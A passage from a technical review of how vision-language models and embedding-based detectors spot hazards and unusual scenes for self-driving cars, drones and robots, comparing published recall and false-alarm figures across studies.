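Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA used about 10,000 videos from the dashcam company Nexar for fine-tuning. They cut the videos into clips of four to six seconds and used human labels to sort them into normal driving, near-collisions and collisions. The test set had 66 clips of each kind.

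| Model | Collision recall | Near-collision recall | False positive rate | Accuracy over three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1, untuned | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 35% |
| Cosmos-Reason1, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 77% |
| NVILA-8B, untuned | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 39% |
| NVILA-8B, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 86% |

(The paper prints 0.0075 for the untuned Cosmos-Reason1's near-collision recall, but its other figures imply 0.08.)

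The untuned Cosmos-Reason1 labeled almost everything normal. Fine-tuning raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.00 to 0.69 for collisions. Many of the remaining errors were mix-ups between collisions and near-collisions, a distinction that matters little for an alarm. The published figures imply that the fine-tuned Cosmos-Reason1 flagged about 86% of all events as either a collision or a near-collision, and NVILA about 96%.

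Performance depended heavily on the training data and frame rate. Only about 1,000 of the 53,000 clips showed collisions, and a model trained on this mix had an F1 score of 0.00 for them. The team had to repeat the collision clips 15 times in the training data. Accuracy fell from 76% at 30 frames per second to 41% at one frame per second, since the critical moment often lasts only 5 to 15 frames.

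These are good results for recognising a crash, but they do not measure early warning because the clips include the crash. The false positive rates are also based on only 66 normal clips. Even if NVILA's 3% rate held on the road, a monitor checking consecutive five-second clips would raise about 22 false alarms an hour.

Results were much weaker in *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B to warn drivers before dangerous events. The system checked for danger once a second, and an alarm counted as correct if it came within the five seconds before the event. Recall was 0.88 per video, but only 19% of alarms were correct. Together with the study's other figures, this implies a false positive rate of about 0.41 per second, before a further step that merges alarms into fewer warnings for the driver. An untuned Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had lower recall (0.71)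 and similar precision (17%). Open-BADAS, a specialised collision predictor built on a video model, did almost as well as the fine-tuned VLM, with a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 18%.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning makes a model worse at detecting unfamiliar hazards, but Bhat and colleagues found that it cost Cosmos-Reason1 some general abilities. After fine-tuning without examples of written reasoning, the model no longer explained its answers, even when asked to. Adding such examples restored the explanations, but the model was then right 63% of the time when it reasoned in writing, compared with 77% when it answered directly. Training only on multiple-choice questions also made it worse at following open-ended instructions.

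That is concerning because a monitor for semantic anomalies depends on general knowledge. But the test clips came from the same collection as the training clips and had the same three labels, so they cannot show how the model would handle something like a sofa in the road. Manalu and colleagues' test of rare events included seven models fine-tuned for driving, which showed no consistent advantage over general models. The two groups differ in size and underlying model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

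Wang and colleagues, however, offer some evidence that fine-tuning does not tie a model to the cameras and roads in its training data. They tested their system on 221 clips of human drivers taking over from a driver-assistance system, drawn from a source they had not used in training. Its recall was 89%, against 74% for a comparison system. A better test of breadth would evaluate the same model, before and after fine-tuning, on kinds of hazard excluded from the training data.

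### Searching recorded drives

Models can also search recorded driving video for rare events. Developers of self-driving cars need these scenes for training and testing, but the scenes are hard to find among huge amounts of uneventful video. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) presents a search system for this purpose that runs on a single consumer graphics card.

In one system, an object detector first lists everything that might be in the images, including doubtful detections. Three VLMs then check the list against the images and describe the scene, and a fourth model combines their reports into a set of searchable tags, such as construction or bad weather. On 108 hand-picked difficult frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, the system found 96.6% of the correct tags (recall), and 71.2% of the tags it assigned were correct (precision). A search using CLIP had a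 recall of 47.5% and a precision of 68.3%. Adding the object list raised the best single VLM's recall from 81% to 93%.

The recall of 0.966 is impressive, but searching recorded footage is easier than warning of hazards while driving. The system took about a minute per frame, which is acceptable overnight but would be useless in a moving car. That gave it time to consult several models and compare their answers. A false match also does less harm, because it takes up a few seconds of a reviewer's time and does not make a car brake. Finally, the system only has to establish that a frame shows roadworks, which is often easier than predicting whether the traffic around them is about to become dangerous.

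Vehicle operators could use such a tool to search old recordings for hazards their vehicles have missed before, such as ramp closures, ahead of the next software release. Nguyen and colleagues describe how Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026, after more than a dozen incidents in which its vehicles missed ramp-closure signs and drove into motorway construction zones. The companies also use these models for other jobs. Guillen-Perez cites Waymo's EMMA, which turns camera images into driving actions, and Manalu and colleagues report that leading commercial systems have begun to use video models to narrate a drive as it happens. These are researchers' descriptions of the companies' work, and they include no detection rates.

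### Why the rates cannot be ranked

In the table below, recall on real footage ranges from 0.12 to 0.98, but much of that range comes from differences between the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 has a recall of 0.85 or 0.12 on the same clips, depending on whether early warnings count. The tests also differ in their share of positive cases and in what counts as one false alarm, which can be a single wrongly flagged second or a whole wrongly flagged drive.

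| Study and model | Data | What the model had to detect | Share of positive cases | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*: four LLMs (2023–24) | 12 described images | A scene of a kind that had made a vehicle fail | 100% | 8 to 11 of 12, at a threshold of 50% | No ordinary scenes |
| Manalu and colleagues: GPT-5 (2025) | 1,709 clips | A collision or other rare event | 100% | 0.98, or 0.47 with the right explanation | No ordinary scenes |
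| Al Maruf and colleagues: three small VLMs (2025–26) | 500 images | A major hazard, usually latent | 89% | Accuracy of 0.88–0.89, the same as always answering "hazard" | Included in accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 306 clips | A coming accident, at least one second ahead | 66% | 0.85, or 0.12 if the first warning must not be early | On 82% of ordinary drives |
| Vasileva: Kimi-K3.1-Pro (2026) | 180 clips also rated by people | A coming accident, half a second ahead | 83% | 0.59 (people: 0.84) | People: 13% of hazard-free excerpts |
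| Bhat and colleagues: fine-tuned NVILA-8B (2026) | 198 clips | A collision or near-collision within the clip | 67% | 0.96 | 3% of normal clips |
| Wang and colleagues: fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B (2026) | 1,219 videos | An event in the next five seconds | 65% of videos, about 12% of seconds | 0.88 per video | About 41% of seconds without a coming event |
| Guillen-Perez: three VLMs and a judge (2025) | 108 frames | The right tags for a recorded scene | Frames chosen for difficulty | 0.97 of tags | 29% of assigned tags were wrong |

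## Can a monitor spot anomalies by comparing embeddings instead of asking a question?

Most of the monitors described so far prompt a model for a verdict in words, which takes time because the model generates its answer piece by piece. Embedding a scene takes only one pass through the model, and comparing two embeddings is simple arithmetic. In 2024, Sinha and colleagues built a monitor called AESOP, whose fast detector compares the embedding of each new scene with those of scenes the robot has already handled safely. AESOP queries a slower LLM only after an alarm, to determine whether the anomaly matters.

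### Distance from past experience

AESOP needs a collection of normal observations, such as recordings of past drives. For each observation, a program takes a prompt template that describes the robot and the monitor's job, and fills in the robot's task and a list of the visible objects. An embedding model then converts the whole text into one embedding. In early trials, embedding only an object's name failed to capture how the object related to the robot and the rest of the scene.

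A new scene with embedding e receives the score

s(e) = −maxᵢ [(eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)],

where e₁, …, e_N are the stored embeddings and the fraction is the cosine similarity. The score is therefore minus the similarity to the closest stored scene. It is −1 for a perfect match and rises as the scene becomes less familiar. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ, which comes from the normal scenes themselves:

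τ = the smallest q for which (number of stored scenes with s₋ᵢ(eᵢ) ≤ q) / N ≥ α.

Here s₋ᵢ(eᵢ) is the score of stored scene i against all the other stored scenes. The calculation must leave out scene i, which would otherwise match itself and score −1. Sinha and colleagues mostly set α to 0.95, for an intended false alarm rate of 5%. New normal scenes will trigger false alarms at that rate only if they resemble the stored scenes as closely as the stored scenes resemble each other.

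Suppose a car has five stored scenes, with these invented similarities:

| Stored scene | Similarity to the closest other stored scene | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: car ahead, green light | 0.93 (B) | −0.93 |
| B: car ahead, red light | 0.93 (A) | −0.93 |
| C: bus ahead, green light | 0.90 (A) | −0.90 |
| D: cyclist at a stop sign | 0.88 (B) | −0.88 |
| E: empty country road | 0.81 (D) | −0.81 |

With α = 0.8, four of the five scores must be at or below the threshold, so τ = −0.88. The car now meets a truck carrying a traffic light. This scene's similarities to scenes A to E are 0.84, 0.83, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.70, so its score is −0.84. That is above the threshold, and the detector raises an alarm. A taxi waiting at a green light, with a highest similarity of 0.91, passes as normal. With α = 0.95, all five scores must be at or below the threshold, so τ rises to −0.81, the country road's score,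 and the detector misses the truck.

Sinha and colleagues reported results using the five closest matches instead of only the closest one. A single match worked poorly when the store held few normal scenes, but the choice made little difference once the store covered those scenes well.

Researchers use the same principle for robot arms. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) includes a comparison method that clusters embeddings from successful runs and scores a new image by the distance from its embedding to the nearest cluster centre.

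### Tests on written scenes

Sinha and colleagues first tested the detector on scenes that existed only as text, with at most three objects in each:

- a warehouse robot sorting objects on a conveyor belt (1,551 scenes), with anomalies such as a leaking bleach bottle
- a self-driving taxi (840 scenes), with anomalies such as a blank speed limit sign
- an air taxi that takes off and lands vertically (18,400 scenes), with anomalies such as a swarming flock of birds

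They compared nine embedding models with GPT-4, which gave its verdict either in one word or after reasoning about each object in writing. On the air-taxi scenes, the hardest of the three sets, accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MPNet embeddings (110 million parameters) | 0.93 |
| Mistral embeddings (7 billion parameters) | 0.94 |
| OpenAI Ada 002 embeddings | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, one-word verdict | 0.75 |
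| GPT-4, written reasoning | 0.86 |

MPNet has very few parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for a language model. It still beat GPT-4's written verdicts, but only under good conditions. The store held 80% of the normal scenes, enough to cover almost every normal concept, meaning an object or a combination such as "icy helipad". MPNet's accuracy fell to 0.83 when α, which sets the threshold, was 0.75 instead of 0.95.

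Accuracy rose steadily with the share of normal concepts in the store, but adding more scenes brought diminishing gains. This is because the score depends only on the closest matches, so another scene with a familiar helicopter changes almost nothing, while the first scene with a blimp prevents false alarms about blimps.

Storing a variety of normal objects probably also helps the detector catch anomalies. If the store contains only a few kinds of flying object, normal scenes lie far apart, so the threshold has to allow large distances. The detector can then mistake a swarming flock for a variation on a "flying bird". Sinha and colleagues suggest that storing other normal objects, such as blimps and quadcopters, makes this mistake less likely.

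The comparison favoured the embeddings because the tests defined an anomaly as a departure from the robot's normal experience, and only the embedding detector had access to that experience. GPT-4 had to infer what was normal from general knowledge. Sinha and colleagues considered it unreasonable to give GPT-4 the stored scenes, partly because its prompts were limited in length. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so a fairer test is now possible. The tests also drew their normal concepts from a fixed list, which a real city does not have, so near-complete coverage was achievable.

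### The CARLA comparison

The next test used the stop-sign and traffic-light scenarios that Elhafsi and colleagues had built in CARLA. This is the full comparison, including the text and image prompts discussed earlier:

| Input | Method | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | GPT-4, one-word verdict | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Object list | The 2023 monitor, written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
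| Perfect object list | MPNet embeddings | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Perfect object list | Mistral embeddings | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Image | SCOD | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Image | Mahalanobis distance | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Image | GPT-4V, one-word verdict | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Image | GPT-4V, written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Image | CLIP embeddings | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Image | CLIP embeddings, test routes left out of the store | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

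Mistral's embeddings have the highest balanced accuracy, but most of their apparent lead over the 2023 monitor seems to come from better object lists. Sinha and colleagues gave the text embeddings perfect lists, while the 2023 monitor used lists from OWL-ViT. With correct descriptions, the 2023 monitor's published rates on the same kinds of scenario imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.96, close to Mistral's 0.95, although that monitor needed only one alarm per event.

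CLIP and GPT-4V both worked directly from the images, so neither had this advantage. CLIP generated no text but matched the balanced accuracy that GPT-4V achieved when it wrote out its reasoning.

MPNet, which had done very well on the written scenes, missed almost a third of the anomalies here. Its accuracy tended to fall as the number of objects in a scene grew, while Mistral's stayed about the same. The small model may therefore work well only on simple scenes.

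### Why new roads trigger false alarms

In the main CARLA test, the store included normal frames from the routes on which the anomalies appeared, so the test resembled a car encountering something odd on a road it drives regularly. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from the store, CLIP's false positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.57.

They attribute the rise to CLIP's embeddings, which reflect how a scene looks as well as what it contains. An unfamiliar street can therefore be far from every stored scene even if nothing on it is odd. An object list omits most of this visual detail, and Mistral's text embeddings did hold up better, although their false positive rate still rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

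The threshold calculation probably made things worse. It leaves out one frame at a time, but the frames just before and after it stay in the store and look almost the same. Normal scenes therefore appear to have very close matches, which makes the threshold strict, even though a frame from a new road has no such near-duplicate.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, found a similar sensitivity in real photographs. They compared each new image with Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded mainly in Germany, using the average cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary Cityscapes images, the detector caught 76% of the images in Lost and Found, which shows real objects lying on roads, but only 46% of Cityscapes images to which a generative model had added odd objects.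 The edited images kept their original backgrounds, so the detector may have done better on Lost and Found partly because those images show different locations. The objects also differed, so the size of this effect is unclear.

The detector flagged about 97% of snowy scenes and practically every image from an Indian driving collection when it used a probability model fitted to the CLIP embeddings. The alarm would sound almost continuously in a car moved from Germany to India. It would carry some information, since Keser and colleagues found that software trained on Cityscapes labelled the Indian images more accurately when they looked more like its training data. But it would be useless for picking out a single odd object on an Indian street.

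### Comparing parts of the image

One embedding for a whole image can hide a small object, and it gives no indication of where the anomaly is. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, therefore compared parts of images. They used DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, which divides a picture into 256 small patches and produces an embedding for each. The score of patch j is

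sⱼ = −maxᵢ,ₖ cos(e⁽ʲ⁾, eᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where eᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is patch k of stored image i. (The formula printed in the paper also takes the maximum over j, which would give a single score per image, but the paper's heatmaps show a separate score for each patch.)

In a second version, an object detector and a segmentation model outline each object, and the system averages the patch embeddings inside the outline. Both versions discard very small flagged areas. To set the threshold, the team left out whole drives instead of single frames to avoid near-duplicate frames.

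They tested both versions on the CARLA anomalies against GPT-4o, in its November 2024 version. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate:

| Scenario | GPT-4o | Patches | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light on a truck | 0.30 / 0.06 | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.11 |
| Strange object | 0.62 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.37 / 0.18 |
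| **All** | 0.33 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.17 |

These are per-frame rates, so they are not comparable with the 2023 monitor's per-event recall. The object version caught more anomalies than GPT-4o but raised far more false alarms. Its F1 score was slightly higher (0.51 against 0.47), and its balanced accuracy, calculated from the table, was about the same (0.64 against 0.65).

The patch version flagged 4% of the billboard frames and 33% of the normal frames in that scenario. This failure is unsurprising because patches of stop signs and billboards both have close matches in the store, and cutting the image into patches removes much of the information about how they fit together. An outline around a whole object preserves some of that information, which may explain why the object version did better on trucks and billboards.

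Some of the successful detections were also less impressive than they appear. In one example, the patch version flagged the Cybertruck, which was absent from the stored scenes, but not the traffic light on it. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that this version responds mainly to visual novelty.

### Similarity to named dangers

A monitor can also compare the scene with written descriptions of danger, which removes the need for stored drives. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, defines a hazard score based on CLIP:

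Λ(x) = max_{h ∈ H} cos(f(x), g(h)) − max_{n ∈ N} cos(f(x), g(n)).

Here f(x) is the image's embedding, g turns a phrase into an embedding, H is a list of hazard phrases, and N is a list of safe ones. The score is the image's highest similarity to any phrase in H minus its highest similarity to any phrase in N. The monitor classifies the image as a hazard if the score is positive. For example, if the highest similarities are 0.26 for H and 0.23 for N, the score is 0.03.

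Richards's hazard list has six phrases, covering pedestrians, cyclists, stopped vehicles, debris, construction zones and emergency vehicles. The five safe phrases include "a clear lane ahead" and "an empty intersection".

AESOP's detector and the hazard score fail in different ways. AESOP can flag a loose horse on a motorway even if nobody anticipated one, because no stored scene resembles it. It can also flag a harmless new building for the same reason. It may miss a child running into the road if the store contains many similar streets with children on the pavement.

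The hazard score works on a new road without any recordings, but it covers only the hazards on the list. Richards's list has no phrase for an animal or traffic lights on a truck. CLIP might still match the horse to one of the six hazards, but only by luck. The list also includes everyday events, so a pedestrian who is using a crossing as intended matches a hazard phrase very well.

Richards scored 2,000 road photographs and got a plausible ranking, with open roads scoring lowest and dense traffic or obstructions scoring highest. Richards was testing how image damage changes the score and had no hazard labels, so the study does not measure recall.

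Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tested a similar score on about 200 dashcam videos of unexpected hazards, together with ordinary driving. They gave each of seven hazard categories its own phrases, paired with descriptions of safe driving. They measured how well the alarms overlapped in time with the hazard, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.67 for low visibility and 0.53 for animals, but only 0.23 for debris and 0.04 for emergency scenes. Greer and colleagues suggest that CLIP loses small objects when it shrinks the image and cannot recognise flashing lights from a single frame.

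When an alarm in any category was enough, the system flagged 96% of the hazard clips but also 66% of the normal ones. Also requiring a match with a general hazard phrase lowered these figures to 92% and 30%. These results are probably optimistic, because the team chose the alarm thresholds on the same videos. The results also depended on the choice of phrases. Using a different pair for construction zones cut that category's combined score from 0.56 to 0.31.

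A score can also change before an accident without responding to the hazard. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, studied a CLIP score in a simulated car race. Their score subtracts the average match with four danger captions from the average match with four safe ones. It fell about 20 time steps before collisions, which looks like an early warning, but several checks pointed to another cause:

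- The fall averaged 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away, and only 0.34 when it was close.
- Negating the four safe captions left the fall almost unchanged, at 0.51 standard deviations instead of 0.53.
- Captions about unrelated scenes reversed it, so that the score rose before collisions.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measured how much the image resembled a racing car on a track, the scene common to the captions. A car that drifts off course fits that description less well and is also more likely to crash. The result may not carry over fully to Richards's score, which uses best matches instead of averages and a more varied set of phrases. The checks also used a small version of CLIP that barely separated the safe captions from the dangerous ones. Still, the checks show that a score can fall before collisions for reasons other than the hazard,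 so a correlation with accidents is weak evidence that the score detects danger.

### A list of dangers written by a language model

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) describe a system that asks a large model, before or during normal operation, to name ways the robot could fail in its surroundings, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". The system then measures how close descriptions of known safe scenes are to each danger. It raises an alarm if a new description is closer to a danger than nearly all of the safe ones were. The alarm threshold therefore depends on the safe scenes instead of being fixed at zero.

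Comparing embeddings can detect some unusual combinations. For example, a person and a ladder may each be safe, but the embedding of a person on a ladder is close to that of "Worker Injury".

The team tested the method on invented descriptions for a boat and a road vehicle, and on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. People wrote the dangers for the first two tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet named them for the robot. The table gives balanced accuracy:

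| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | Legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| About ten dangers, Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| About ten dangers, Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| About ten dangers, OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Only the word "Safe", best embedding model | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
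| o4-mini, asked directly | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Comparing scenes with the single word "Safe" worked little better than chance, so using specific dangers clearly helped. In a separate test on drone scenes, asking a model to list more dangers, up to 50, generally improved detection.

On each of the three tests, the best embedding model beat every model that answered a direct question. But a different embedding model won each time, and a designer would have to choose one before knowing the results. Voyage AI's embeddings scored 0.97 on the boat and 0.73 on the legged robot, while o3-mini, which was asked directly, scored between 0.83 and 0.87 on all three tests.

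## Can these models tell a dangerous scene from a merely unusual one?

AESOP's fast detector flags harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. The slower LLM then decides whether the robot can carry on or needs a fallback, a safe manoeuvre prepared in advance.

### The air taxi's decision

Sinha and colleagues tested this decision on their written air-taxi scenes. Every scene was anomalous, so a model could not score well just by recognising anomalies. For example, a plane on a known flight path was unusual but harmless, while a fighter jet required a fallback. Some models answered "continue" or "fallback" immediately, and others first assessed each object in writing.

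| Model | Written reasoning | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | No | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Llama 2 was close to chance, since it called for a fallback almost as often for harmless anomalies as for dangerous ones. Without written reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo called for fallbacks too often, and GPT-4 missed about a third of the dangers. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo called for a fallback less often, GPT-4 did so more often, and both became more accurate.

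The warehouse scenes were easier. GPT-4 judged all of them correctly, with or without written reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo also caught every danger, but it flagged 73% of the harmless anomalies as dangerous without written reasoning and 52% with it. In a trial with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, and GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly let the landing continue.

GPT-4's result is encouraging, but the scenes were short texts with at most three objects, and the wording often made the danger obvious, as in "a building rooftop on fire". Models can also overreact to written descriptions. In tests by Ganai and colleagues, GPT-4o recognised every dangerous road-vehicle scene but also flagged 77% of the safe ones. On descriptions from the legged robot's construction room, it caught 89% of the dangers and flagged 60% of the safe scenes. The reasoning model o3-mini flagged only 7%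 of the safe vehicle scenes and 20% of the safe construction-room scenes, but it missed about a quarter of the vehicle dangers. Ganai and colleagues suggest that such models can read too much into a description.

### Two labels for every picture

Indukuri and colleagues directly tested whether VLMs can tell hazardous scenes from anomalous ones. They generated 610 images of settings such as construction sites and natural disasters, of which 213 were safe, 113 only anomalous, 111 only hazardous and 173 both. They used equal numbers of images from each class in the tests.

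The prompt asked the model to inspect a scene on behalf of first responders and defined both terms. A hazard had to involve realistic and immediate harm to people or danger to property. The model had to decide on the two labels independently and justify them briefly.

The team tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and three Mistral models of different sizes, with three styles of prompt:

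- The zero-shot prompt told the model to identify concrete sources of harm and to assess irregularities separately.
- The few-shot prompt replaced those instructions with four worked examples, one from each class.
- The chain-of-thought prompt asked about hazards, then about anomalies, and only then for the labels.

The table gives the range across the six models when given images. The false positive rates are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from precision and recall because half of the test images showed a hazard.

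| Prompt | Hazard recall | Hazard precision | Hazard false positive rate | Hazard F1 | Anomaly F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.89–0.95 | 0.60–0.77 | 0.27–0.63 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.46–0.74 |
| Few-shot | 0.79–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.19–0.28 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.63–0.72 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.96–0.99 | 0.60–0.73 | 0.36–0.66 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.67–0.72 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the models missed almost no hazards but flagged between a third and two-thirds of the images without one. With worked examples in the prompt, they raised considerably fewer false alarms but missed more hazards. The examples may not explain the whole drop in false alarms, however, because the few-shot prompt also left out the instruction to look for sources of harm.

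The F1 scores make the models look better than they are, because a model that labeled every image hazardous would score 0.67. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The best hazard score, 0.85, is clearly above 0.67, but the anomaly scores are mostly around 0.7. When given worked examples, Gemini 3 Flash detected 79% of the anomalies but also reported anomalies in about 41% of the images that had none.

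To score both labels together, Indukuri and colleagues used the Hamming loss, the share of all labels that are wrong:

H = (number of wrong labels) / (2 × number of images).

If a model calls an anomalous but safe scene both anomalous and hazardous, one of its two labels is wrong, so that image has a loss of 0.5. Random guessing would average 0.5, and perfect labels would give 0. The best result was 0.23, from Gemini 3 Flash with images and worked examples. That loss, together with the model's precision and recall, implies that it put only about 54% to 69% of the images in exactly the right class.

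When the team replaced each image with a detailed written description, scores tended to fall, especially for anomalies. They had expected the change to help because the model would no longer have to extract the context from the picture. With the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4.1's anomaly F1 dropped from 0.69 to 0.57 because it found 52% of the anomalies instead of 70%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the descriptions without being told the task, so they may have omitted or understated the detail that mattered, as OWL-ViT's descriptions sometimes did for the 2023 monitor.

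Indukuri and colleagues conclude that VLMs often mistake the unusual for the dangerous. Their published scores only partly support this, because they combine false hazard alarms on unusual scenes with those on ordinary ones. Half of the images without a hazard were unusual, so a model that raised false alarms only on unusual scenes would have a false positive rate of at most 50%. Ministral 14B reached about 66% with chain-of-thought prompting, so it must also have flagged roughly a third or more of the ordinary safe scenes. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 36%, so mistaking the unusual for the dangerous could explain all of its false alarms, but so could a general tendency to flag hazards.

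### Emergencies and their harmless look-alikes

For *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) generated 100 pairs of images, each with an emergency and a safe scene that looks much like it. In one pair, one image shows a person who needs resuscitation and the other shows a class practising on a mannequin. The pairs cover accidents, medical emergencies and natural disasters. Three people checked every image, and the team edited the images until all three agreed that the emergency clearly needed intervention and the other scene was clearly safe.

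The researchers asked 17 VLMs whether each situation appeared dangerous or safe. Recall ranged from 70% to 100%, and the models called between 31% and 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. The false positive rates below come from the supplement to the conference version of *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2026). (The main text gives lower rates for the three commercial models, 38% to 42%, but these do not fit its own precision and recall.)

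| Model | Emergencies flagged | Safe look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90% | 48% |
| InternVL3-8B | 80% | 31% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 70% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 66% |

Larger models did better in the Qwen family, but not consistently in other families. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 raised fewer false alarms than the smaller and larger versions, but missed more emergencies.

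All 17 models misjudged the same seven safe scenes, including a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen, a flood on a poster and a person with ketchup stains that looked like blood. The cinema and poster scenes resemble the billboard that stopped a Tesla.

In most of the other errors, the models recognised the objects but exaggerated the risk. One model judged people harvesting carrots to be in danger because they wore no gloves or goggles, and another warned that the soil might collapse and bury a farmer. Harvesting carrots is not unusual, so a separate label for anomalies might not prevent this mistake.

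These false positive rates come from safe scenes chosen to look like emergencies. GPT-4o's rate, 54% here, could be much lower on ordinary streets or in ordinary kitchens. The problem also occurs with real photographs. On 25 pairs of them, the published figures imply that GPT-4o flagged 44% of the safe scenes and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 76%.

Choi and colleagues also told four of the models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk that required action. Precision rose and recall fell in all four. Separately, they varied the alarm threshold on the models' predicted probabilities. They concluded that false alarms still dominated at the threshold with the best F1, but their figures imply that missed emergencies were more common. At that threshold, InternVL3-8B would have flagged about 18% of the safe scenes and missed 37% of the emergencies. The excess of false alarms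 therefore depends partly on the threshold. Changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, and InternVL3-8B distinguished the paired scenes poorly at either setting.

### Does asking two questions reduce the overreaction?

Indukuri and colleagues ran their own prompts on the same 200 images. If a model labeled a scene anomalous but not hazardous, they counted it as safe. If the model labeled it both, they counted it as dangerous. A model could therefore label a scene as strange without raising an alarm. Their zero-shot prompt was significantly more accurate on average than the original question (p = 0.0022).

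This is evidence that a better prompt helps, but it does not show that the second label was responsible. The new prompt also defined a hazard as something that would realistically cause immediate harm and stated that normal activities in an appropriate setting are safe. Either change could have stopped a model from flagging carrots. A cleaner test would keep the definition of a hazard and remove only the question about anomalies.

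The few-shot prompt had given the best hazard scores on the team's own images, but it did poorly here, particularly with Ministral 14B. Its four examples came from the team's collection, so they may have been a poor guide to a different set of pictures. The ketchup was again mistaken for blood, and a second label cannot correct that error if the model identifies the scene as an injury.

### What counts as unusual, and for whom?

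People also find the distinction difficult. The researchers on the 2026 study labeled their images independently, then discussed them to reach agreement, and they found it harder to agree on anomalies than on hazards. They excluded images on which they could not agree, which made the remaining labels more reliable but removed borderline scenes that a working monitor would have to judge. The annotators were few and not safety experts, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed before discussion. Some of the models' low anomaly scores may therefore be due as much to the unclear concept of an anomaly as to the models' poor judgement.

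Written safety rules offer a firmer standard. *General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim et al., 2026) defines a hazard as a violation of a written safety rule. Its dataset contains 3,006 images of traffic, construction sites and warehouses, and 54 rules drawn mainly from workplace safety regulations and road law. For each rule, the model has to decide whether the scene complies with it, violates it or falls outside its scope. Annotators can judge whether a scene breaks a rule about ladders more consistently than whether it looks dangerous, and operators can change the rules without collecting new examples.

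But no list of rules will cover every strange combination, and breaking a rule is not always dangerous. Ng and colleagues also removed clauses containing words such as "except" and "unless" to make the rules unambiguous, but context often matters most in the exceptions. For example, a car should stop at a red light unless a police officer is waving it through.

Much of this evidence comes from prompts that left out the robot's task. Choi and colleagues asked only how the situation appeared, and Indukuri and colleagues asked on behalf of first responders. Sinha and colleagues did name the aircraft and its current task. The keyboard was harmless because it lay beside the drone's landing place, but it might have been a reason to divert if it had been on the landing place. A model that cannot tell whether a scene looks dangerous in general might do better when the prompt states the robot's task,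 but these image tests cannot show whether it would.

### Is a false alarm the safer mistake?

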